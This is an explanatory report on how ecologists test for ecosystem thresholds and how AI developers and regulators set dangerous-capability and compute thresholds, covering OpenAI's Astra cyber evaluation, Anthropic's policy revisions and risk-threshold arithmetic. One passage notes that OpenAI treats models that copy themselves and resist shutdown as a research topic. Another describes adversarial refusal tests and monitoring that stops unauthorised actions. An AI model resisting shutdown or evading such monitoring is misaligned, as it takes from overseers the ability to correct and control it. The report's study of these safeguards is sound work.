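The result is zero only if the responses have the same distribution at every pressure. The quantile ratio measures how much the spread of responses changes with pressure. At each pressure, a band holds the middle 90 percent of responses, and the ratio is the width of the widest band divided by that of the narrowest (strictly, the 99th percentile of the widths divided by the 1st). Hartigan's dip test measures how far a distribution departs from one with a single peak, so it is positive when responses form two or more clusters.

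The team judged the first two results by shuffling the pressure values among the measurements 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data gave a value as large as the real one. The table shows the outcome and how the tests performed on simulated data, described below.

| Test | What makes it positive | Positive cases, out of 36 | Simulated thresholds with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
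| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Any change in responses with pressure, gradual or abrupt | 23 | Still positive |
| Quantile ratio | A change in the spread of responses | 8 | Weakens quickly, unless all sites share one threshold |
| Hartigan's dip test | Two or more clusters of responses | 0 | Fails at moderate noise |

The spread of responses changed in eight cases. It narrowed as pressure rose in two of them and widened only at the strongest pressure in three. The team counted the other three as consistent with a threshold: the effects of land-use change on mammal abundance, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on microbial respiration. In 12 of the 36 cases, neither the responses nor their spread changed detectably with pressure.

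The team judged that the three cases that widened only at the strongest pressure should not count, because a large enough impact will transform any system. But a threshold near the top of the tested range would produce the same pattern, so the count could be as high as six. It could also be lower, because a test at the usual 5 percent level gives about two false positives in 36 tries.

When the team combined all the cases on a common scale of pressure, ecosystems typically changed 1.5-fold to twofold. The typical change grew with pressure, and responses became more varied mainly at the extreme end. Even at the weakest pressures, some ecosystems changed more than fivefold. This is good evidence that ecosystems can suffer serious damage well before pressure reaches any threshold that policymakers might set.

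### What the tests could have missed

To check their methods, the team generated artificial data from nine patterns, four without a threshold and five with one. They added random noise of known strength, made 1,000 data sets at each strength, and counted how often each test was positive. Without noise, the tests together recognised the thresholds, except that the dip test failed when some sites had a threshold and others responded gradually. Moderate noise made the dip test useless. The quantile ratio also lost power quickly when the threshold lay at a different pressure at each site. It remained reliable when all sites shared the same threshold, but the team consider that unlikely in nature.

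The dip test fails so soon because scatter among sites merges the two clusters into one peak. Suppose half the sites have crossed a threshold that shifts their log response ratio by d, and the ratios in each half are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The combined distribution has two peaks only if d is greater than 2s. For a threshold that doubles the response, d is 0.69, so the two peaks merge once s passes 0.35.

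The real data were noisier than that. If the responses at weak pressures follow a bell curve around zero and one in twenty exceeds a fivefold change in either direction, s is about 0.8. A threshold would then have to change the ecosystem about fivefold to produce a second peak. This estimate is rough because it mixes different pressures and ecosystems. Still, it means that finding no clusters in any of the 36 cases is weak evidence against thresholds of ordinary size.

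The paper's main text and methods section seem to conflict on how reliable its tests are. According to the main text, the tests reliably identify thresholds only in nearly ideal data, unless every site has the same threshold. According to the methods section, they detected thresholds with high reliability as long as the noise was less than half the size of the underlying pattern, "at least for the KL and QR tests" (the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the quantile ratio).

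Most of the conflict comes from the word "detect". The Kullback–Leibler divergence is positive for noisy data that contain a threshold, but it is also positive when the response is gradual, so it can show that pressure matters but can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual response. That depends on the other two tests. The dip test fails at moderate noise, and the quantile ratio can also be positive when the average and the spread of the responses both grow gradually. For the quantile ratio, the two statements still conflict when thresholds differ between sites. The main text is safer to rely on, because the description of the simulation results repeats its warning that detection falls rapidly with noise.

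The team also suggest that a threshold hidden by very strong noise no longer matters ecologically, because natural variability overrides it. That may be true of variability within one ecosystem, but much of the noise in pooled data comes from differences between places, which don't occur within any single place. If a lake turns cloudy at a particular nutrient level, that threshold matters to the people who live beside it, even if the next lake turns cloudy at twice that level.

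The study shows that thresholds are rarely detectable in pooled data, but they could still be common. Three detections in 36 cases would mean three or four real thresholds if the tests caught nine out of ten, and about 30 if they caught one out of ten. The simulations suggest that the tests' power varies greatly with noise and with how much thresholds differ between sites, and nobody knows those quantities for the real cases. Hillebrand's team acknowledge that failing to detect thresholds doesn't show they are absent. Their practical conclusion, that managers cannot use pooled data to find where thresholds lie, doesn't depend on whether thresholds are rare or just hard to detect.

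They are less convincing about slow shifts, which the experiments could have missed because few lasted longer than some tens of generations of the organisms involved. The team replies that the idea of thresholds becomes untestable if short observation can always explain why none was found. But longer studies could test it, at least for organisms that reproduce quickly.

### Documented cases without a total

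Steven Lade and three colleagues, most of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, objected in 2021 that field and experimental evidence has already established thresholds in a variety of ecosystems, and that a failure to find them in pooled data does not invalidate that evidence. They point out that the team's own simulations show that noise and differences between sites can hide real thresholds. They add that a single ecosystem's threshold can move over time as several pressures act on it together, and that researchers may observe the ecosystem for too short a period or at the wrong spatial scale.

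Experiments on whole ecosystems provide the best support for this view. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes one in which researchers gradually increased the number of predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until its community of organisms shifted. Such an experiment follows one lake through a known change in one pressure, so differences between lakes cannot obscure the result.

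Hillebrand's team replied that they had never denied that such cases exist. They were asking what share of all ecosystems these cases represent. A researcher who finds a threshold can publish it as a case study, but one who looks and finds none will struggle to make a paper out of that result. The published cases could therefore be a small fraction of the thresholds that exist or all of them. The team's data avoid this particular bias because almost none of the people who took the original measurements were looking for thresholds.

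Documented cases establish that some ecosystems have thresholds, and pooled data can't overturn that. But a list of positive cases can't show how common thresholds are, because nobody has counted the ecosystems where researchers would have found no threshold.

Some items on the list may also not belong there. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met the criteria for a true one. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, lists five criteria for a critical transition: an abrupt shift over time, a reinforcing feedback, a gradual change in the control variable, two clusters of states, and hysteresis. The lake met some of them, but its second cluster was only beginning to form,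 and a proper test for hysteresis would need a longer record with several swings between wet and dry years. A reported shift can fail these criteria because it was not a tipping point or because the record is too short to tell.

Hillebrand, Kuczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Thresholds and tipping points are tempting but not necessarily suitable concepts*, accept that ecosystems can shift rapidly between corals and seaweed, between water plants and floating algae, and between forest and savanna. They suggest that most of these shifts happen where the whole community depends on one species or group, such as reef-building corals, so when pressure becomes too great for that group, the rest of the community changes too. In communities without such a group, records over time mostly show some species steadily replacing others.

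Delays can also make a threshold hard to locate. Species may survive for generations in a habitat that can no longer sustain them, so by the time a shift becomes visible, the pressure may be well past the level that caused it. Hillebrand and Kuczynski's group cite sediment records of Foraminifera, single-celled organisms that drift in the sea. As the Atlantic warmed after the last ice age, their communities changed gradually and kept changing for several thousand years after the temperature had settled.

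### Lakes, drylands and forests

Other researchers have tested one type of ecosystem at a time to avoid mixing many kinds of pressure. Shallow lakes are an important test because ecologists cite them more often than any other ecosystem as having two stable states. The theory predicts that at phosphorus levels of roughly 50 to 200 micrograms per litre, a lake will have either clear water with many plants or cloudy water full of algae, with nothing in between.

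Davidson and colleagues examined 780 shallow lakes in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States, using chlorophyll concentration to measure algae. Fish, weather and ice cover scatter the relation between nutrients and algae in a single summer, so one year of data can't show whether lakes have two states. Averaging over several years removes much of the scatter. If lakes have two states, the averages should form two groups, and a single line relating algae to nutrients should fit no better than before. If lakes have only one state, the averages should lie closer to the line. Simulations of lakes with and without two states matched these predictions.

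The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes with a single state. Their chlorophyll levels formed one cluster, and so did their distances from the line. Phosphorus and nitrogen together explained 46 percent of the variation in chlorophyll in single-year data from the 902 lakes. In the 99 lakes with enough years for a five-year average, they explained 71 percent in single-year data and 84 percent in the averages.

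Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time". Their data support a narrower claim, that two states are not the usual pattern in these lakes. Only 27 lakes had five-year averages when they restricted the analysis to the middle range of nutrients, to check for two states that occur only there. In the main simulation, the equations give cloudy lakes almost four times as much chlorophyll as clear ones at the real lakes' average nitrogen level, so the method might miss two states that are closer together.

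Attempts to restore lakes add to the case against two stable states. Managers have cleared cloudy lakes by removing fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. If the clear state were stable at the lake's nutrient level, it should have lasted. Davidson and colleagues report that the water gradually became cloudy again where nutrients did not also fall, typically within five to ten years. The 2026 review of early warning signals still treats shallow lakes as the standard example of a system with a tipping point.

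The evidence for thresholds is stronger in drylands, regions where rain supplies less than 65 percent of the water that the air could evaporate. In *Global ecosystem thresholds driven by aridity*, Berdugo, Delgado-Baquerizo and colleagues compared 20 features of drylands around the world, using maps and satellite data for about 51,000 points, field surveys and leaf measurements. Their control variable is aridity, which is 1 minus the ratio of rainfall to potential evaporation. They found that drylands change in three phases as aridity rises, with plant productivity dropping at about 0.54, soil fertility at about 0.7, and plant cover and the number of plant species at about 0.8.

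All 20 features responded non-linearly, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Hillebrand's result, because Berdugo and colleagues' method counts far more responses as thresholds. They first compared a straight line with curves. Whenever a curve fitted better, they looked for the aridity at which the response jumped or changed its slope. If a smooth curve fitted better than any broken line, they still recorded its point of sharpest bend as the threshold, so every curved response has one. With tens of thousands of data points, even a slight bend is enough for a curve to fit better than a straight line. The study therefore shows that curved responses are normal in drylands, but not how many of them are abrupt.

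Eight of the sets of dryland measurements, including those for soil carbon and plant cover, fell into two clusters, as one would expect of a system with two stable states. Berdugo and colleagues warn that this does not prove that places can tip from one state to the other, which only records over time could show. One of the eight is the sand content of the soil, which depends largely on geology, so two clusters can arise without a tipping point.

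Comparing wet and dry places at one moment is also an imperfect substitute for watching a single place dry out, since the places may differ in other ways. In *Prevalence and drivers of abrupt shifts in global drylands*, Berdugo, Delgado-Baquerizo and colleagues later looked at changes over time. They found that abrupt shifts accumulate near the aridity values that the comparison between places had identified, especially where semi-arid land gives way to arid land. This agreement makes it much less likely that the thresholds merely reflect other differences between the places.

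*Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization*, published in October 2026, cites evidence that about half of the world's drylands show abrupt shifts. Some theorists had expected fewer, because vegetation that grows in spots or stripes can adjust to drought patch by patch. In the paper's models, about 54 percent of transitions still involved the abrupt loss of at least half the plant matter. Strong swings in rainfall and rapid evolution made such losses more common. The modelled figure depends on the range of conditions the researchers chose to simulate, so its closeness to the observed share may be partly luck.

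A single ecosystem can respond abruptly to one pressure and continuously to another. *Phase transition in a dryland shrub–grass ecosystem*, from November 2026, describes drylands in which shrubs give way abruptly to grass as rainfall increases, with a range of rainfall at which either can persist. As disturbance grows, the same vegetation changes continuously into desert. A count of ecosystems with thresholds would have to specify the pressure and the response each time.

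In Africa, South America and parts of Australia, satellite images show two clusters of tree cover, forest and savanna, at intermediate rainfall. This is one of the main reasons for thinking that tropical forests can tip. Sarania and colleagues looked for the same pattern in northeastern India by sorting the land into 100 mm bands of rainfall and plotting how often each level of greenness occurred in each band. They found a single cluster in every band. They plotted frequencies because average greenness can rise smoothly even when the land switches from one cluster to the other.

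The Indian result is an exception to the pattern elsewhere, but it comes from an unusual landscape. The driest parts of the region are mostly high mountains, so rainfall there changes together with temperature and elevation. Farming has replaced much of the savanna and grassland in the Brahmaputra valley, which may have removed part of a second cluster. The images also had a resolution of only 1 km, and the researchers note that smaller patches of grassland and forest do exist side by side.

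General reviews since 2023 differ more in tone than in substance. *A multi-realm perspective on applying potential tipping points to environmental decision making* (2023) calls regime shifts well documented, and Global Tipping Points (2023) says that complex dynamics across several scales can make thresholds hard to detect in observations. Both statements are consistent with Hillebrand's results.

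*Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* (Gough, Buma and colleagues, 2024) goes further, calling non-linear threshold responses to disturbance common but difficult to predict. In its example, a forest that loses half its trees to an insect outbreak may not lose half its growth, because some forests absorb substantial damage with little loss until the disturbance becomes more severe. That is a threshold in the wide sense, but a tipping point only if the forest stays in its new state after the disturbance ends. The paper's support for "common" is also a collection of examples, without the total number of cases needed to work out how often thresholds occur.

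### Why the debate stays stuck

Norberg and colleagues set out to explain why this argument has lasted so long. The group includes Hillebrand and researchers from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, so both sides of the exchange over pooled data took part. They modeled their work on a collaboration between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had held opposing views on whether to trust expert intuition and worked out together when each was right.

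One cause they identify is that an ecosystem's response depends heavily on context. A team studying drylands and a team studying Danish lakes can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct. Each side can then choose the setting that suits its case, and evidence from another setting gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

Another cause is the way ecologists develop theories. Norberg and colleagues separate demonstration, which collects cases that support a theory, from investigation, which estimates what proportion of all relevant cases support it. A hundred documented thresholds would be strong evidence that thresholds are normal if ecologists had examined 120 ecosystems, but weak evidence if they had examined 10,000. Norberg and colleagues argue that research on tipping points has spent too long on demonstration, partly because journals prefer clear positive results.

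They also think that ecologists regularly object that a study finding no threshold used unsuitable data, but more readily accept a single observed jump as evidence of a threshold, even though something else may have caused it. Lade's group raised the objection about unsuitable data, and in that case it was sound, because the simulations had shown how much the data could hide. The same caution should apply to reports of jumps.

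Urgency makes the problem worse, because governments need advice before scientists have settled their disputes, and simple messages reach them most easily. Researchers also come to identify with their theories. Norberg and colleagues say the angry exchange between Montoya's and Rockström's groups over planetary boundaries did not seem to bring the sides closer, and they find the later exchange over pooled data much more objective. While a dispute is unsettled, policymakers can pick the side that suits their other interests and still claim to follow the science.

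They recommend that researchers test several hypotheses at once and that journals ask authors to state which research tradition they come from. Their most encouraging example is from fisheries. Boris Worm had suggested by extrapolation that the world's fish stocks could collapse by 2048, and Ray Hilborn strongly criticised him, including in a debate on American public radio. The two then joined a working group together and published an influential joint paper.

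## How do AI developers and regulators set dangerous-capability thresholds?

Ecologists can look for thresholds in lakes and drylands that have already changed, but AI developers want to set theirs before the harm they fear has ever happened, so they have to reason from scenarios. They describe how someone could use an AI system to cause a disaster, or how the system could cause one itself, and then work out which ability to test for.

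Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy setting dangerous-capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one that December. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

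Governments have begun to build on companies' safety frameworks. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own framework. In both places companies choose their own thresholds, although the EU code sets criteria for how they manage risk.

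### From a feared harm to a test

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model, Astra, had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, which comes from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

Setting a threshold starts with identifying a harm to prevent. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, it is concerned that a lone attacker could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

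Not every severe harm gets a threshold. OpenAI also asks whether AI could plausibly cause the harm, whether tests can track the danger, whether people could already have caused it with tools available in about 2021, and whether the effects would be immediate or impossible to undo. Requiring a test is reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything, but a serious danger can then go without a threshold because testing methods lag behind. OpenAI treats AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown as a research topic for now, because its threat models for them are not mature enough.

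The next step is to write the threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could come about. A simple threat model for an attack on a well-protected computer system has four steps: find a flaw in the software, turn it into a working attack, get past the other defences, and do the damage. Developers then look for the step where AI help would matter most. Suppose an attacker has only a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that the defenders don't know about, but a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of the other three steps. The attack then succeeds 0.7 percent of the time. If an AI system made one of the easier steps certain, this would rise to 0.8 percent, but if it raised the chance of finding a flaw to 50 percent, the attack would succeed 36 percent of the time.

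These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's reasoning is similar. OpenAI writes that operations using new methods or zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

The threshold describes an ability that would remove this scarcity. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets, given only a general goal.

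No test measures this ability directly, so developers choose tests that stand in for it. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a warning sign, and slower studies by experts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the protections of both.

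OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the threshold. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would carry over to other critical systems. OpenAI intends its framework to work this way, with people weighing test scores together with everything else they know.

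A test can miss abilities that a determined attacker would bring out, so developers add a safety margin. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. It also acts before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of testing in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before it announced that the model had reached the threshold.

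In its first policy, Anthropic tried to state its margin as a number, a buffer of sixfold further scaling between the tests and the dangerous ability. In an October 2024 entry in its revision log, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on rough predictions. A 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but gave no number for that distance.

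Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, acts in two stages to leave a margin before its main thresholds. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels below those thresholds in some areas. When a model reaches one, the company assesses and reduces the risk in proportion to how large the risk is, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The last step is to attach safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for models at its High level, and also during development for models at Critical, the next level up. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent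 for Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had not finished preparing this last step when Astra arrived. In its 2025 framework, it committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it was still planning the update while holding back parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes a framework for the new practices as a work in progress.

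Other companies follow parts of the same procedure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviews 12 company policies. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven cover methods for bringing out a model's full ability during tests.

### Wording, baselines and decisions

The table compares one threshold from each of the three best-known frameworks. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company has since clarified. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

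| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.3 (May 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Example threshold | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | "Sufficient uplift" in major cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
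| Baseline | The pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None in the threshold itself |
| Who decides | Anthropic; a separate trust can request outside review of its risk reports | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |

The three thresholds differ in how much they leave to interpretation. Google DeepMind's depends almost entirely on what "sufficient" and "severe" mean. Jackson and colleagues also quote a more exact one from Magic, a smaller developer, which is met when the cost of finding new zero-days falls at least tenfold for an expert attacker. Meta starts with outcomes, such as automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network, and then lists the abilities that would make each one possible.

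Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline rises as those tools improve. Suppose each generation of models makes an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the last, and each becomes publicly available before the next arrives. Every new generation would then give 1.5-fold uplift over the moving baseline, while uplift over the fixed baseline would exceed sevenfold by the fifth generation.

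A moving baseline is a reasonable way to measure how much risk one more release adds. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is free to download. But many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release crossing a threshold. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

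OpenAI has kept its fixed baseline for the threshold but may adjust its safeguards. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

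Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows that a baseline can be ambiguous even when it has dates. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean that researchers become twice as productive, or that AI abilities improve twice as fast. The second is harder to achieve because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the second.

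*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met this threshold. The company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a document dated a day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The statement about research will be harder for outsiders to check, because they can test a model but not a company's expectations.

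All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Google DeepMind, nobody can deploy a model broadly until an internal body has approved a written argument that it is safe, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

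Anthropic has gone somewhat further in involving outsiders. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors to the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The trust also approves the reviewers. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

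### Lines that companies have moved

OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for persuasion, which rated a model Critical, the highest level, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the need for wider solutions does not release OpenAI from its own responsibility. This objection is strong for the Critical level. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous however well society prepared, and keeping that threshold would have barely constrained OpenAI while its models were far below it.

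OpenAI also turned nuclear and radiological weapons into a research topic. It gave a more specific reason here, saying that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that attackers still need materials that are very hard to get. OpenAI can't study the threat properly outside a classified setting.

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both with the single threshold about compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists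 further updates to that threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The same rewrite changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers do not.

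Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. The argument has force because total risk does depend on every developer, but each developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic partly addresses this with commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. In version 3.1, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is weaker than an obligation to pause.

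In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks and added protection against insiders. Anthropic had loosened its ASL-3 security standard, then its stricter set of protections, in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish change logs, but a log can show that a threshold's wording changed without showing whether the company now accepts more risk. To show that, the company would have to state how much risk it accepts.

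### Stating how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and size of a harm. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

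By comparison, OpenAI's framework defines the size of a severe harm but gives no figure for how likely one may be. OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A short calculation shows how a risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. Let n be the number of groups that seriously attempt a catastrophic attack each year, p each group's chance of success without AI, u the factor by which AI help multiplies that chance, and s the share of attempts that get past the developer's safeguards. As long as the result is small, the extra yearly risk from the AI system is about

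extra risk = n × p × (u − 1) × s.

Suppose ten groups try each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and there are no safeguards, so s = 1. If society accepts an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the capability threshold should be set at an uplift of 11. If it accepts only 1 in 10,000, the threshold should be set at an uplift of 2. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would raise the first threshold from 11 to 101, which is why developers pair each threshold with safeguards.

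The threshold would also fall from 11 to 2 if society still accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk but 100 groups were trying each year. Better intelligence gathering could in principle establish the number of groups, but it can't settle how much risk people ought to accept, which is also true of research on planetary boundaries. A company that states only a capability threshold still assumes a number of groups and an acceptable risk, but readers can't see those assumptions or separate the estimate from the value judgment.

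Koessler and colleagues want companies to make that judgment openly. They list three trade-offs in it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to deal with uncertainty about both. Stating an acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk a profitable model turns out to carry.

They nevertheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable. In the example above, n and p could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a company that wanted to release a model would have an incentive to choose low values. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and as only one of several considerations in companies' decisions about a particular model. They think regulators have the most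 legitimacy to set risk thresholds, since the public bears the risk.

Companies have not taken up the suggestion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The researchers conclude that companies may be unable to show that their thresholds are in the right place.

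The scores measure written commitments, so a company that manages risk well but writes little about it would score poorly. The scoring also involves judgment, and the scores predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 54 percent, which suggests that parts of the benchmark require methods no company in the industry has yet adopted.

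Jackson and colleagues recommend using Bayesian networks to make the estimates less arbitrary. In these networks, each uncertain quantity is a node, arrows show which quantities influence others, and each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Researchers can fill in the tables using test results, crime statistics or expert estimates, and they can update one table when new evidence arrives without rebuilding the model.

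The case study is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. It covers more realistic messages, better personalisation, automated infrastructure and larger volumes, as well as the AI tools that defenders use.

An example with invented numbers shows why all of these matter. Suppose a convincing message fools 2 percent of recipients and a clumsy one fools 0.5 percent. If AI raises the share of convincing messages from 30 to 80 percent, the share of recipients fooled rises from 0.95 to 1.7 percent. If the criminals also send 20,000 messages instead of 10,000, the number of victims rises from 95 to 340. Better filters that block half the messages reduce it to 170. A test of writing ability alone would have shown a 2.7-fold increase in convincing messages, while the number of victims, after filtering, rises 1.8-fold.

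The paper illustrates a method and does not set a definitive threshold. Phishing is one of the easier cases, because it happens constantly and leaves plenty of data. For a catastrophic attack that has never happened, experts would have to guess many of the probabilities. The network would show each guess so that others could challenge it, but someone would still have to decide how many extra victims are too many.

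### Computing power as a control variable

Regulators have also set a limit on the amount of computation used in training, which is much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has to meet stricter requirements. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to do that many.

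A developer can calculate this control variable before training begins, when no one can yet test the model's abilities, but it gives little information about what the finished model can do or how people will use it. Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing.

A fixed computing threshold also exempts more capable models as training methods improve. If new methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model just below the EU threshold would match one that had previously needed almost 9 × 10^25 operations.

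## Do AI capabilities and the harms they enable rise smoothly or in jumps?

A limit on training compute is a sensible first filter only if more compute reliably brings more ability, and more ability brings more danger. That depends on three relationships that people often treat as one: how ability changes with time or compute, how success at a given task changes with ability, and how expected harm changes with ability. Ability has mostly risen smoothly, though very fast. Success at a given task can climb steeply as ability rises. Researchers have measured harm at only a few levels of ability.

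### Ability against time

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. To estimate the horizon, METR tests each system on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a smooth curve to its success rate as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

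In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The estimate from the old tasks was 165 days for the same period. On the new set, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

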